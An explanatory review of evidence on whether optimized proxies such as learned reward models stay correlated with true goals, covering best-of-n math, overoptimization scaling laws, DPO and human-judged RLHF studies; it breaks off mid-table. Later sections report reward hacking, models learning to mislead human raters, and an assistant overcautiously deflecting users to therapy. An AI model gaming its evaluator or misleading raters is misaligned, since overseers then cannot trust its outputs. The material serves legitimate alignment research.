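# Do moderately optimized proxies stay correlated with the true goal? The evidence

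## What it means for a proxy to hold up under optimization

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. Schools use test scores as a proxy for learning, and websites use clicks as a proxy for interest. AI developers train reward models on people's preferences between outputs, then use the models' scores as a proxy for what people find helpful. Goodhart's law is the standard warning about all such proxies. It comes from a 1975 remark on monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, though most people know it in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

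The adage doesn't specify how much optimization makes a proxy fail, or how quickly it fails. People can keep using a proxy with some restraint if it fails only under extreme optimization, but not if it fails as soon as they start optimizing it. If the failure is gradual, they also have time to notice it, which they may not if it is sudden. How proxies fail is an empirical question, and the evidence comes from settings as different as language models and school districts, so comparing it requires some common terms.

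Suppose a visitor to a large city wants a good dinner. How much the visitor will enjoy the meal is the *target*, and nobody can measure it beforehand. The average star rating on a review site is the *proxy*. If the visitor just walked into the nearest restaurant night after night, those dinners would make up the *base distribution*, meaning the outcomes that occur before anyone optimizes the proxy. *Optimization pressure* is how hard the visitor leans on the rating: comparing three restaurants is light pressure, and sorting the whole city by stars is heavy pressure. Pressure can also come from the other side, since owners who live off their ratings work to raise them. (Strathern's "target" is the thing people aim at, in other words the proxy. In the technical usage the target is the goal itself.)

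Whether the rating "holds up" when the visitor leans on it can mean three different things:

1. Correlation: among the restaurants still in the running, do the better-rated ones still tend to be better?
2. Direction: would leaning harder on the rating make the dinner better still?
3. Level: is the dinner at least better than one at the nearest restaurant?

The answers can differ. Suppose someone narrows a city's five thousand restaurants to the ten with the highest ratings. Among those ten, the difference between 4.8 and 4.9 stars says almost nothing about the food, so the correlation has nearly gone, but any of them is still likely to be better than the nearest restaurant. If the very highest ratings belong to restaurants that give away desserts in exchange for reviews, going from the top fifty to the top one makes dinner worse. The direction is then negative, though the level may still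 be well above zero.

Researchers use terms for proxy failure that describe different things, which causes confusion. *Overoptimization* is defined by direction, as the range of optimization pressure in which raising the proxy further lowers the target. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead defines reward hacking by level, as optimizing a proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy (the behaviour before optimization). The paper defines a proxy as a score that correlates with the true reward over the situations the base policy encounters. For example, average vehicle speed can be a proxy for short commutes. The two correlate under ordinary human driving, but the definition doesn't require them to correlate in any other situation.

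Whether optimizing a proxy leaves the true goal above or below its starting level can also change as optimization pressure grows. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) contains a theorem, called "Goldilocks' law", that even with very little information about the true goal, some proxy exists that lifts an agent above the starting level, provided that constraints keep the agent's capabilities low enough. Without those constraints, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy based on so little information ends far below the starting level.

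### Best-of-n sampling and the measurement of pressure

The simplest way to apply a known amount of optimization pressure is *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n options from the base distribution, scores each with the proxy, and keeps the highest-scoring one. For a language model, that means generating n answers to the same question and showing the user only the one with the top score.

Researchers usually convert n into a *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the optimized distribution has moved from the base distribution. Take an output that the optimized process produces, work out how many times more likely it is now than it was before, take the natural logarithm of that ratio, and average over outputs. The unit is the nat. For best-of-n the result is

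log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the base distribution can be derived by ranking all possible outputs by proxy score and giving each a position u between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). Single draws from the base distribution are uniform on this scale, while the best of n draws has density nuⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1. Because the uniform density is 1, nuⁿ⁻¹ is also the ratio of new to old likelihood, and the KL divergence is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) over the winners. This equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u among winners is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

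Choosing the best of 16 candidates applies 1.84 nats of optimization, and choosing the best of a thousand applies 5.9. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 candidates, so researchers at OpenAI regard best-of-n as suitable only for small amounts of optimization.

The formula is an upper bound, although many papers have treated it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that it is accurate when the n draws are unlikely to contain repeats, as with long texts, but can be far too high otherwise. In their counterexample, which has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69 nats), but the formula grows without limit as n increases.

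KL divergence is also a poor way to compare optimization methods, though it works well within a single method. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reinforcement learning, which alters the model step by step, requires far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect. A model can change in ways that increase KL divergence without affecting the proxy or the target.

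### A proxy that loses its correlation and keeps working

Suppose the target and an independent error each follow a standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1), and the proxy is their sum. The correlation between proxy and target is then 1/√2, or about 0.71.

Best-of-16 raises the average target by about 1.25 standard deviations, best-of-1,000 by about 2.29, and best-of-60,000 by about 3.0. In each case the winner's average proxy score rises twice as much, so exactly half of the proxy gain is real. According to a formula in Gao and colleagues' paper, when target and error are independent and normal, the real share of any proxy gain equals the target's variance divided by the sum of the two variances, here 1/(1 + 1). This share is the same at every level of selection pressure, so more pressure always raises the target on average.

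The gains do slow down, but mostly not because of flaws in the proxy. They would slow in the same way with a perfect proxy, which would yield 1.77 for best-of-16 and 3.24 for best-of-1,000. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved that for a normally distributed target, no selection method that uses K nats can raise the average by more than σ√(2K), where σ is the target's standard deviation. Doubling this ceiling therefore takes four times as many nats. They also found that tuning on a learned reward model behaves much like using noisy comparisons to choose among normally distributed draws. The example is therefore a reasonable first model of such tuning, though not of the decline that can follow the peak.

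Now look at the correlation. The table shows what happens to it inside ever smaller groups from the top of the proxy ranking.

| Group, ranked by proxy | Correlation of proxy and target within the group | Average target, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| All options | 0.71 | 0 |
| Top half | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Top 10% | 0.38 | 1.24 |
| Top 1% | 0.30 | 1.88 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.25 | 2.38 |

The correlation falls by more than half, while the target rises with every row of the column. Statisticians call this effect *range restriction*. Within the top 1%, the proxy scores have a standard deviation of only 0.44, compared with 1.41 in the full population. The part of the target that the proxy cannot predict keeps its full standard deviation of 0.71. The proxy therefore explains a smaller share of the target's variation, and the correlation shrinks. The underlying relation is unchanged, since one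 extra point of proxy still predicts half a point more of target, in the top 1% as in the whole population.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that in the normal case the correlation inside the top group goes to zero, although extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call it "benign" when the correlation vanishes but the target keeps rising. They treat correlation as only a first check, and one of their results shows how unreliable it is. If the target and the error are both normal and the target varies more, a positive covariance between them raises the correlation at the top but lowers the average target at a given high proxy score, compared with the independent case.

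The correlation can also be zero when the target has stopped improving. El-Mhamdi and Hoang work through a case in which the target is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed. Once the proxy threshold passes 1, any further rise in the proxy comes entirely from error. The correlation is then exactly zero, and the average target stays constant (at 0.90 if the average error is 0.1). A near-zero correlation alone does not distinguish this case from the normal one, where more selection still raises the average target.

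A falling correlation does not imply that optimization has become useless, but people infer it anyway. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes a "weak" regime in which the correlation falls toward zero and optimization becomes useless. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of reward hacking in legal reasoning models, uses two diagnostic tools that would disagree about the normal example. The first is a rolling correlation between proxy and true reward over recent outputs. The paper treats a value near 1 as healthy and a drift toward 0 as failure. For the winners of best-of-1,000, the correlation would be about 0.3, which would suggest that the proxy is failing. The second tool, the Regret Gap, compares the rise in the average proxy with the rise in the average true reward, at an exchange rate fitted early in training. It would correctly stay at zero, because the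 rate in the normal example is two to one throughout.

### Four ways for the link to fail

The normal example includes only one way a proxy can fail, and real proxies can fail in other ways too. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms.

The example shows *regressional* failure, in which selecting for a high proxy score also selects for errors that raise the score. The restaurant with the best rating in the city is probably very good, but it probably also got lucky with its reviewers. The essay *Why the tails come apart* applies similar arithmetic to wealth. If intelligence and conscientiousness contribute equally and independently to getting rich, the very smartest people will not be the very richest.

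In *extremal* failure, selection reaches a region where the old relation between proxy and target no longer holds. For example, wind speed depends on height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a rule learned from measurements on low masts fails above that layer.

*Causal* failure comes from the optimizer's own intervention. For example, if a planner uses a wind map to choose a site and fills it with windmills, they may slow the wind enough to make the map inaccurate.

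*Adversarial* failure comes from other agents with their own goals. In the standard story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

Selection alone, as in best-of-n, is enough to produce regressional and extremal failure. Causal failure also requires an agent that changes the world instead of only choosing among existing options, and adversarial failure requires an agent that responds to the proxy. Several of these mechanisms often operate at once.

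Regressional failure differs from the other kinds because, when the error is normal or tightly bounded, it can reduce the gain in the target but never reverse it. Gao and colleagues use this as a test. If this were the only kind of failure present, the target would rise whenever the proxy did. Their measured target eventually fell, so either another mechanism was at work or the error had a different shape. The main candidate for such an error is a heavy-tailed one, in which extreme values are common. They attribute most of the decline to extremal failure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of their environment, adds that extremal failure is harder to anticipate than regressional failure because it involves a sharp change in behaviour as a system scales up.

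*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of the scheme, objects to including the regressional kind. It argues that this kind doesn't seem to be what the original law was about, and that any definition wide enough to include it is very wide. The objection has some force, because Goodhart's remark concerned regularities that collapse under pressure, and in the normal example only the correlation coefficient comes close to collapsing.

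### The shapes a curve can take

Experimenters observe the effects of these mechanisms as a curve of the average target value against optimization pressure. Most such curves have one of four shapes.

The target may show a *continued but discounted gain*, rising with the proxy but by less, as in the normal example. It may reach a *plateau*, where more pressure neither helps nor harms it, as with the exponential error. It may follow a *smooth peak and decline*, as Gao and colleagues measured for learned reward models. In that case, direction turns negative at the peak, while level turns negative only later, if the target falls below its starting value. Or the target may show a *sudden break*, dropping sharply at some threshold of pressure or capability, usually with a change in the kind of behaviour. Some researchers call this a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing.

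The apparent shape of the curve depends partly on the choice of horizontal axis. In the normal example, going from 1,000 candidates to 60,000 adds only 0.7 standard deviations to the target, which looks much like a plateau when plotted against n. Plotted against the square root of the KL divergence, the same numbers lie almost on a straight line. The spacing of the measurements also matters, because an experiment that tests only three or four levels of optimization pressure cannot distinguish a break from a steep slope that falls between two of them.

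## Language models tuned against a learned reward, with a second model as the judge

Tracing such a curve requires measuring the target many times, at closely spaced levels of optimization pressure. If the target is human approval, each measurement requires paying people. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by replacing the people with a model. Their *gold reward model* was a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for its instruction-following model InstructGPT, and they treated its scores as the truth.

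The rest of the design follows ordinary practice. A language model wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and the gold model labeled the better answer in each pair. The researchers made 100,000 such comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score along the way. They set the starting model's average score to zero, so a positive gold score means the tuned model is still better than the starting model.

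Both methods produced a smooth peak and decline. The curves take a simple form when the horizontal axis is d, the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: gain = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between methods and proxies. Roughly, a sets how fast the target improves at first, and b sets how quickly that improvement fades. Gao and colleagues' main explanation for the decline is extremal failure, and its effect shows up in b. For example, a proxy trained on data in which longer answers were better will keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

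A two-parameter formula can fit almost any single hump, so the best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that it predicted new data. The researchers chose it after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the results followed the formula. The reinforcement learning formula also extrapolated well from low to high KL, but the researchers had already seen the high-KL data when they chose it.

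The trend is smooth only when averaged over many questions. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score among 10 candidates was "A sponge", which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. The top answer among 100 candidates was about a tornado full of sharp debris (gold score −0.34), among 3,000 it was about bore holes (0.27), and among 30,000 it was about potholes (0.55).

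The average true reward under best-of-n can change direction more than once as the number of candidates grows. Suppose that the top 0.1% of answers by proxy score are good, the rest of the top 10% are bad, the next 40% are good and the bottom half are bad. The chance of getting a good answer is then 61% with 3 candidates, 5% with 50, and 63% with 1,000. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) is therefore too general in stating a theorem that the average either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once for any bounded true reward. The theorem holds if the true reward rises and then falls just once along the proxy ranking, which is probably close to the truth for averages over many questions.

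### What the curves imply about moderation

Both formulas allow a calculation of how much of the possible gain a cautious optimizer gives up.

For best-of-n, the curve has slope a − 2bd, so it peaks at d = a/(2b) with a gain of a²/(4b). At a fraction x of the peak's d, the gain is x(2 − x) times the peak gain. Half the peak's d therefore gives 75% of the peak gain and, since KL is d squared, requires only a quarter of the peak's KL. The gain returns to zero at twice the peak's d, which is four times its KL.

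For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks where log d = a/b − 1. At a fraction x of the peak's d, the gain is x(1 − log x) times the peak gain, so half the peak's d gives 85% of the peak gain. The gain falls to zero at e (about 2.72) times the peak's d, or about 7.4 times the peak's KL.

| KL, relative to the peak's | Best-of-n: share of the peak gain | Reinforcement learning: share of the peak gain |
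|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 53% | 68% |
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| One half | 91% | 95% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 times | −195% | 0% |

Measured in candidates instead of KL, the gain comes even earlier and its loss even later. If best-of-n peaks at 6 nats, reaching the peak takes about 1,100 candidates. The first 11 use a quarter of that KL and provide three quarters of the gain. Losing the whole gain would take 24 nats, or about 72 billion candidates, although this extrapolates far beyond the 10 nats that Gao and colleagues tested.

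In this setting, the judge's score starts to fall long before it drops below its starting level, so a developer who doesn't know where the peak is should guess low. With best-of-n, stopping at half the peak's KL loses 9% of the peak gain, while continuing to twice the peak's KL loses 17%.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these percentages. First, they follow from the shape of the curve and don't show where the peak lies. The proxy score doesn't show this either, because it keeps rising past the peak, and Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for it. Second, the reinforcement learning formula fails near zero, where its slope is infinite, so the 68% in the first row of the table is less trustworthy than the 95% in the third. Gao and colleagues tried forms with a finite slope, but these either extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

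Developers often restrain reinforcement learning with a *KL penalty*, which subtracts from the proxy score an amount proportional to the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that this worked like early stopping: a heavier penalty made training settle at a lower KL divergence. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. They warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

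In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the design with open models and a 7-billion-parameter judge, and mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate human disagreement. With a single proxy, a penalty heavy enough to prevent the decline also reduced performance considerably, presumably because it kept the model well short of the peak.

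### What moves the peak

Larger proxies are harder to overoptimize. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, b fell smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, they could use the same a for every proxy size and vary only b. Because the gold score peaks at log d = a/b − 1, even a modest fall in b moves the peak much further out. If a/b rises from 3 to 4, the peak comes at 7.4 times as much KL.

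More data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, but above that, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. Training four times on the same comparisons didn't raise the gold score, while training on four times as many distinct comparisons raised it substantially.

The gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical for tuned models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the only two sizes compared. Both peaked at almost the same KL, though the larger model gained less because it started out better.

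In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied a newer kind of proxy, the generative reward model. This is a language model that reads two answers and writes down which is better, sometimes after reasoning about it. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on a 32-billion-parameter judge's verdicts on short stories, then used them to tune story-writing models. Larger proxies generally raised the peak, even when the proxy was larger than the model it was training.

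Accuracy was a poor predictor of how well a proxy would hold up. Proxies that reasoned before answering agreed with the judge more often on a fixed set of stories than proxies that gave only a verdict. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons the verdict-only proxies led to a higher peak, and on average the decline after the peak was about half as large. Within a single training run, a reasoning proxy with 79% accuracy was a better training signal than a later version with 82%. The researchers also trained the two kinds of proxy differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. But the result counts against the hypothesis that proxies with equal error on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimization, for which Gao and colleagues had found weak support.

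Raychev and colleagues also found that, with a reasoning proxy, larger story-writing models peaked sooner. The 8-billion-parameter model peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion one at about step 320, while the smaller ones were still near their best when the measurements ended at about step 460. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding on model size, because a larger model may cover more KL per step. But a stopping point in training steps, chosen on a small model, can be far too late for a large one.

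### Refreshing the proxy

Developers can also replace the proxy as they go, by collecting new comparisons of the tuned model's answers and training a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate what this should achieve. Suppose that a run covers a total distance d in k equal legs, each with a fresh proxy. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

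k × (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)) = d(a − b log d + b log k).

Refreshing thus adds b d log k to the gain but leaves the a term unchanged, so it doesn't correct regressional error. Taken literally, the formula sets no upper limit on the gain, because each leg could run to its own peak, and four proxies would yield four times the peak gain of one. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to break down by the time the legs become very short.

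Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small open models and a 7-billion-parameter judge. Refreshing the reward model helped. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero beyond a KL of about 200 nats, but after several rounds it stayed positive even at high KL. The improvements shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

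Pooling the comparisons from all rounds and restarting each time from the original model worked best. Continuing from the previous round's model, as the formula assumes, worked worst, because a model that had gone past the peak rarely recovered. The test was harsher than the formula's scenario, since every round was a full-length run instead of a short one, but it still suggests that training against a new proxy is a poor way to repair a model that is already past the peak.

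### Methods without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) and related methods train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. They make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, and a parameter controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. With no separate proxy to exploit, one might expect the hump to disappear.

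Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used three direct alignment algorithms to train models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They tried seven settings of the parameter that limits how far a model drifts from its starting point. GPT-4 judged whether each model's summaries beat those in the dataset. The models' win rate rose and then fell as their KL divergence from the starting point grew. In the runs with the loosest limits, the summaries were best after a quarter of one pass through the data and got worse with further training.

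Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fits these win rates with half the error of a parabola in KL. A parabola in d, the shape of their best-of-n formula, fits about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore support the finding that win rates rise and then fall more firmly than they support either equation.

The hump still appears with DPO because DPO still optimizes a proxy. The ratio between an answer's probability under the tuned model and its probability under the original acts as an implicit reward. This reward is fitted to the comparisons, which leave most of it undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers and two contradictory comparisons, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other the reverse. A model that splits its answers evenly between those two perfectly satisfies DPO's training objective,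 but so does a model that always gives the third answer, which appears in neither comparison.

Model size mattered more here than in Gao and colleagues' comparison of two tuned models. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with one of the three methods. This is probably because the tuned model is also its own proxy here, and larger proxies are more robust. The smallest model also relied much more on answer length, a simple cue.

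### How far to optimize with a given amount of data

Gao and colleagues could neatly describe the effect of proxy size, but not the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues gave a law for the effect of data in September 2026. Their judge had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied M, the number of comparisons, from 600 to 300,000. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the datasets covered from 2 to 1,000 prompts. For each proxy, they ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score.

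This peak gain grew very slowly, like the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 99.0% for a line in log M, 80% for √M and 57% for M. The researchers' test couldn't distinguish between the first two fits for this proxy, but it favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies with clean labels.

The theory behind the law extends the ceiling of σ√(2K) on what K nats of optimization can achieve. It adds a second ceiling, set by the data:

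gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The argument for the second ceiling is short. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data reveal nothing about any other answer, so choosing one of those gives only an average result. The most that the data can do is identify the best of the 2pM relevant answers. If the target is normally distributed, the expected value of the best of m draws is at most σ√(2 log m) above average, and the extra 1 in the formula is a technicality.

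The bound implies that optimization should stop when the KL, K, is about log(pM). Stopping earlier leaves some of the information in the data unused, and going further adds KL without any gain that the data can support. Ten times as much data therefore justifies only 2.3 more nats, whatever p is, which is convenient because p is a stylized quantity that would be hard to measure. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by just 37%.

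The rule predicts when further optimization stops helping, but not that it does harm, because the bound levels off where the measured curves fall. In the proof, an ideal proxy scores every answer with the best estimate the data allow. Optimizing such a proxy harder never lowers the expected target, so the decline after the peak must come from the ways trained proxies fall short of that ideal.

The experiments also leave parts of the rule untested. The largest N corresponds to 8.0 nats. If p is close to 1, the recommended budget for the larger datasets exceeds that, and some of the recorded peaks may be the edge of the tested range instead of true turning points. The paper reports that the law also holds for an idealized form of reinforcement learning, which reweighted the 8,192 sampled answers towards those with high proxy scores without actually training a language model.

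The square-root law fits less well when the labels are noisy. In a second set of runs, Aouad and colleagues drew each label at random, giving the better answer a higher chance of winning when its lead was larger. About a third of the labels differed from the clean ones. The law then accounted for 95% to 96% of the variation, below the 97% to 99% given in the abstract. For the smallest proxy, log M without the root fitted slightly better. The researchers suggest that the law needs more data to emerge when labels are noisy. These runs are probably more realistic, because human annotators typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time, according to Coste and colleagues.

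### The judge is a model too

All of these experiments measure the gap between a proxy and a judge that is itself a language model, so they can't detect a gap between the judge and people. The sponge riddle is a small example. The gold model gave 0.48 to the correct answer and 0.55 to the wrong one about potholes, so the wrong answer counted as an improvement by the experiment's standard.

Using a second model as the judge probably makes the curves look better than they would with a perfect judge. The proxies learn from the judge's labels, and in several experiments they come from the same model family as the judge, so they are likely to share some of its flaws. When tuning exploits a shared flaw, both scores go up. Gao and colleagues give correlation between reward models as a reason their synthetic results might not carry over to real settings.

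The story-writing experiments show how much can depend on the judge. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the version of a model that the judge rated highest began with the same line. The judge also rated models trained with a verdict-only proxy above models trained with a reasoning proxy, by 135 points in one setting and 269 in the other. On the usual Elo scale (the rating system used in chess), those leads would mean winning about three quarters of the time overall. When Raychev and colleagues gave a different judge 80 pairs of stories, one from each kind of model, the verdict-only story won 42 times.

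Using a model as the judge also can't show what happens when the tuned model is capable enough to deliberately manipulate its evaluator. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that the smooth curves might not hold for stronger ones. The 2026 experiments don't settle the question, because they only optimize models with up to 8 billion parameters.

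## Language models tuned against a learned reward, with people as the judges

The rise and fall also appears when people judge the results. OpenAI researchers saw it in a project on summarizing Reddit posts, two years before Gao and colleagues did. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used paid labelers both to make the training comparisons and to judge the final summaries. They measured the true goal by how often labelers preferred a model's summary to the one written by the post's author.

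### A sweep of reinforcement learning runs

To test how far they could optimize against a reward model, Stiennon and colleagues tuned a series of language models against an early 1.3-billion-parameter version, using a different KL penalty for each. Under light optimization, labelers liked the summaries better than before. Under heavier optimization, their preference fell behind what the reward model predicted, and eventually the two moved in opposite directions. The researchers call the reward model "anti-correlated" with human preferences at this stage, meaning that when they compared whole models, higher predicted preference went with lower actual preference.

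OpenAI later put the turning point for reinforcement learning at around 10 nats in settings such as summarization. One model in the sweep went far beyond that, reaching 250 nats.

A model can move more than ten nats from its starting point and still do well, though. The project's final 1.3-billion-parameter model ended up 18 nats away, and labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. The final reward model was trained on more data than the early version, including over 8,000 comparisons between summaries by models tuned against that early version. The final model may still have been tuned past the point where labelers would have liked its summaries most.

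The KL penalty was a coarse control on how far tuning moved the model from its starting point. Halving the penalty from 0.10 to 0.05 increased that distance fivefold, from 3.8 to 19 nats. A developer who wants to stop at a particular distance would do better to measure it during training than to rely on the penalty.

Stiennon and colleagues also compared their reward models with ROUGE, a standard automatic score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. They used each as the proxy in best-of-n sampling with up to 2,048 candidates, or 6.6 nats. Human preference peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with the reward models.

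Their data also include a probable case of range restriction. The table gives agreement rates on pairs of summaries from the same 6.7-billion-parameter model, before and after tuning.

| Who agrees with a labeler | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |

The reward model's agreement with labelers dropped by about 7 points, while the labelers' agreement with each other dropped by about 10 points, though the second estimate is noisy (the standard error after tuning is 6 points). The most likely explanation is that the tuned model's summaries were closer to each other in quality and so harder to rank, rather than that the reward model had become a worse proxy. That explanation doesn't account for ROUGE, which fell to chance on pairs where people still agreed with each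 other somewhat.

### Best-of-n with up to 64 candidates

Two other projects had people judge the results of best-of-n sampling. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web through a text-based browser and citing what they found. When a reward model picked the best of 64 answers, people preferred that answer to a single answer from the same GPT-3 model 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model achieved only 58%, and combining the two methods added little to best-of-n alone.

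Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. With 64 attempts the model could visit many more websites, and the reward model could choose among the answers once all the attempts were finished. The reward model had also learned mostly from answers produced without reinforcement learning, which may have made it harder for selection to exploit.

They also trained a second reward model on separate comparisons and used it to predict how human preference would change with n. It predicted well, but they recommend using it in place of human judgments only for models that haven't been trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model.

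In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) had crowdworkers chat with a 52-billion-parameter assistant that showed them the best of 1, 4, 16 or 64 replies. The assistant was clearly better when it chose from more replies.

Neither project found a decline, but choosing the best of 64 candidates amounts to only 3.2 nats. If Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve applied here and peaked at 6 nats, the best of 64 would deliver 93% of the peak gain, and preference would still be rising. The human results fit the early part of that curve, but they don't show how far away the peak is.

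### Splitting the human judgements in half

Bai and colleagues also tried a less labor-intensive way to detect overoptimization. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then tuned language models against the first reward model and tracked the scores from both reward models.

The two scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first reward model gave higher scores than the second, which suggests that the tuned model had begun to exploit quirks the first had learned from its half of the data. Larger reward models were more robust, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

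Both scores can keep rising at different rates, so a gap between them doesn't mean that the target has started to fall. The scores can also agree and both be wrong, because the two reward models probably learned the same mistakes from the same pool of crowdworkers. Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive for this reason.

They therefore also asked crowdworkers to compare snapshots of their final models from different points in training. The models improved significantly, but by much less than the reward model had predicted. Overoptimization accounts for only part of this gap. During training, the reward model scored single replies at the end of existing conversations, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the models. When the researchers used the reward model to score those conversations, a large part of the gap disappeared. Using the original gap to measure the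 effect of Goodhart's law could therefore overestimate the problem considerably.

One failure at Anthropic shows that the same amount of optimization can be too much for one part of a target and too little for another. Bai and colleagues wanted their assistant to be both helpful and harmless. At an earlier stage, many of their tuned models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Deflecting a sensitive question is an easy way to score well on harmlessness, and harmlessness scores had already reached the top of the range in the training data, while helpfulness still had room to improve. They partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of prompts that called for help. Stopping training earlier would have reduced the excess caution but left the assistant even less helpful.

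Human preferences also confirmed that updating the proxy helps. Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on equal amounts of data. One learned only from comparisons of early models' replies, while the other's data also included replies from best-of-n sampling and from models already trained with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant tuned against the second reward model.

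### What raters approve and what is true

So far, we have used human preference as the target. But developers usually want correct answers, and a rater's approval is only a proxy for correctness.

In early work, what raters approved already differed from what developers wanted. Stiennon and colleagues reported that a previous project had produced summaries that labelers rated highly but researchers thought fairly poor. They therefore trained their own labelers closely, and reached 77% agreement between labelers and researchers, compared with 73% among the researchers themselves. Checking facts is harder, and Nakano and colleagues found that labelers struggled to spot subtle fabrications. They also warned that their procedure gave models an incentive to cherry-pick convincing references.

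Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured approval and correctness separately. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means tuning against a reward model trained on people's judgements.) They tuned models with about 7 billion parameters on two tasks where they could check correctness. In the first, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the tests for that problem, 34 on average.

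For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on human judgements of such arguments and one on general chatbot preferences. For programming, they lacked enough human judgements to train a reward model, so they used an automatic check that rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They designed this check to imitate how people evaluate code.

Thirty-five people were then hired to judge the reading answers, with the story in front of them and up to three minutes per answer. Ten students were hired to judge the programs, with up to ten minutes for each. The raters saw outputs from before and after tuning without knowing which were which. Approval rose after tuning, but correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings.

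| Setting | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

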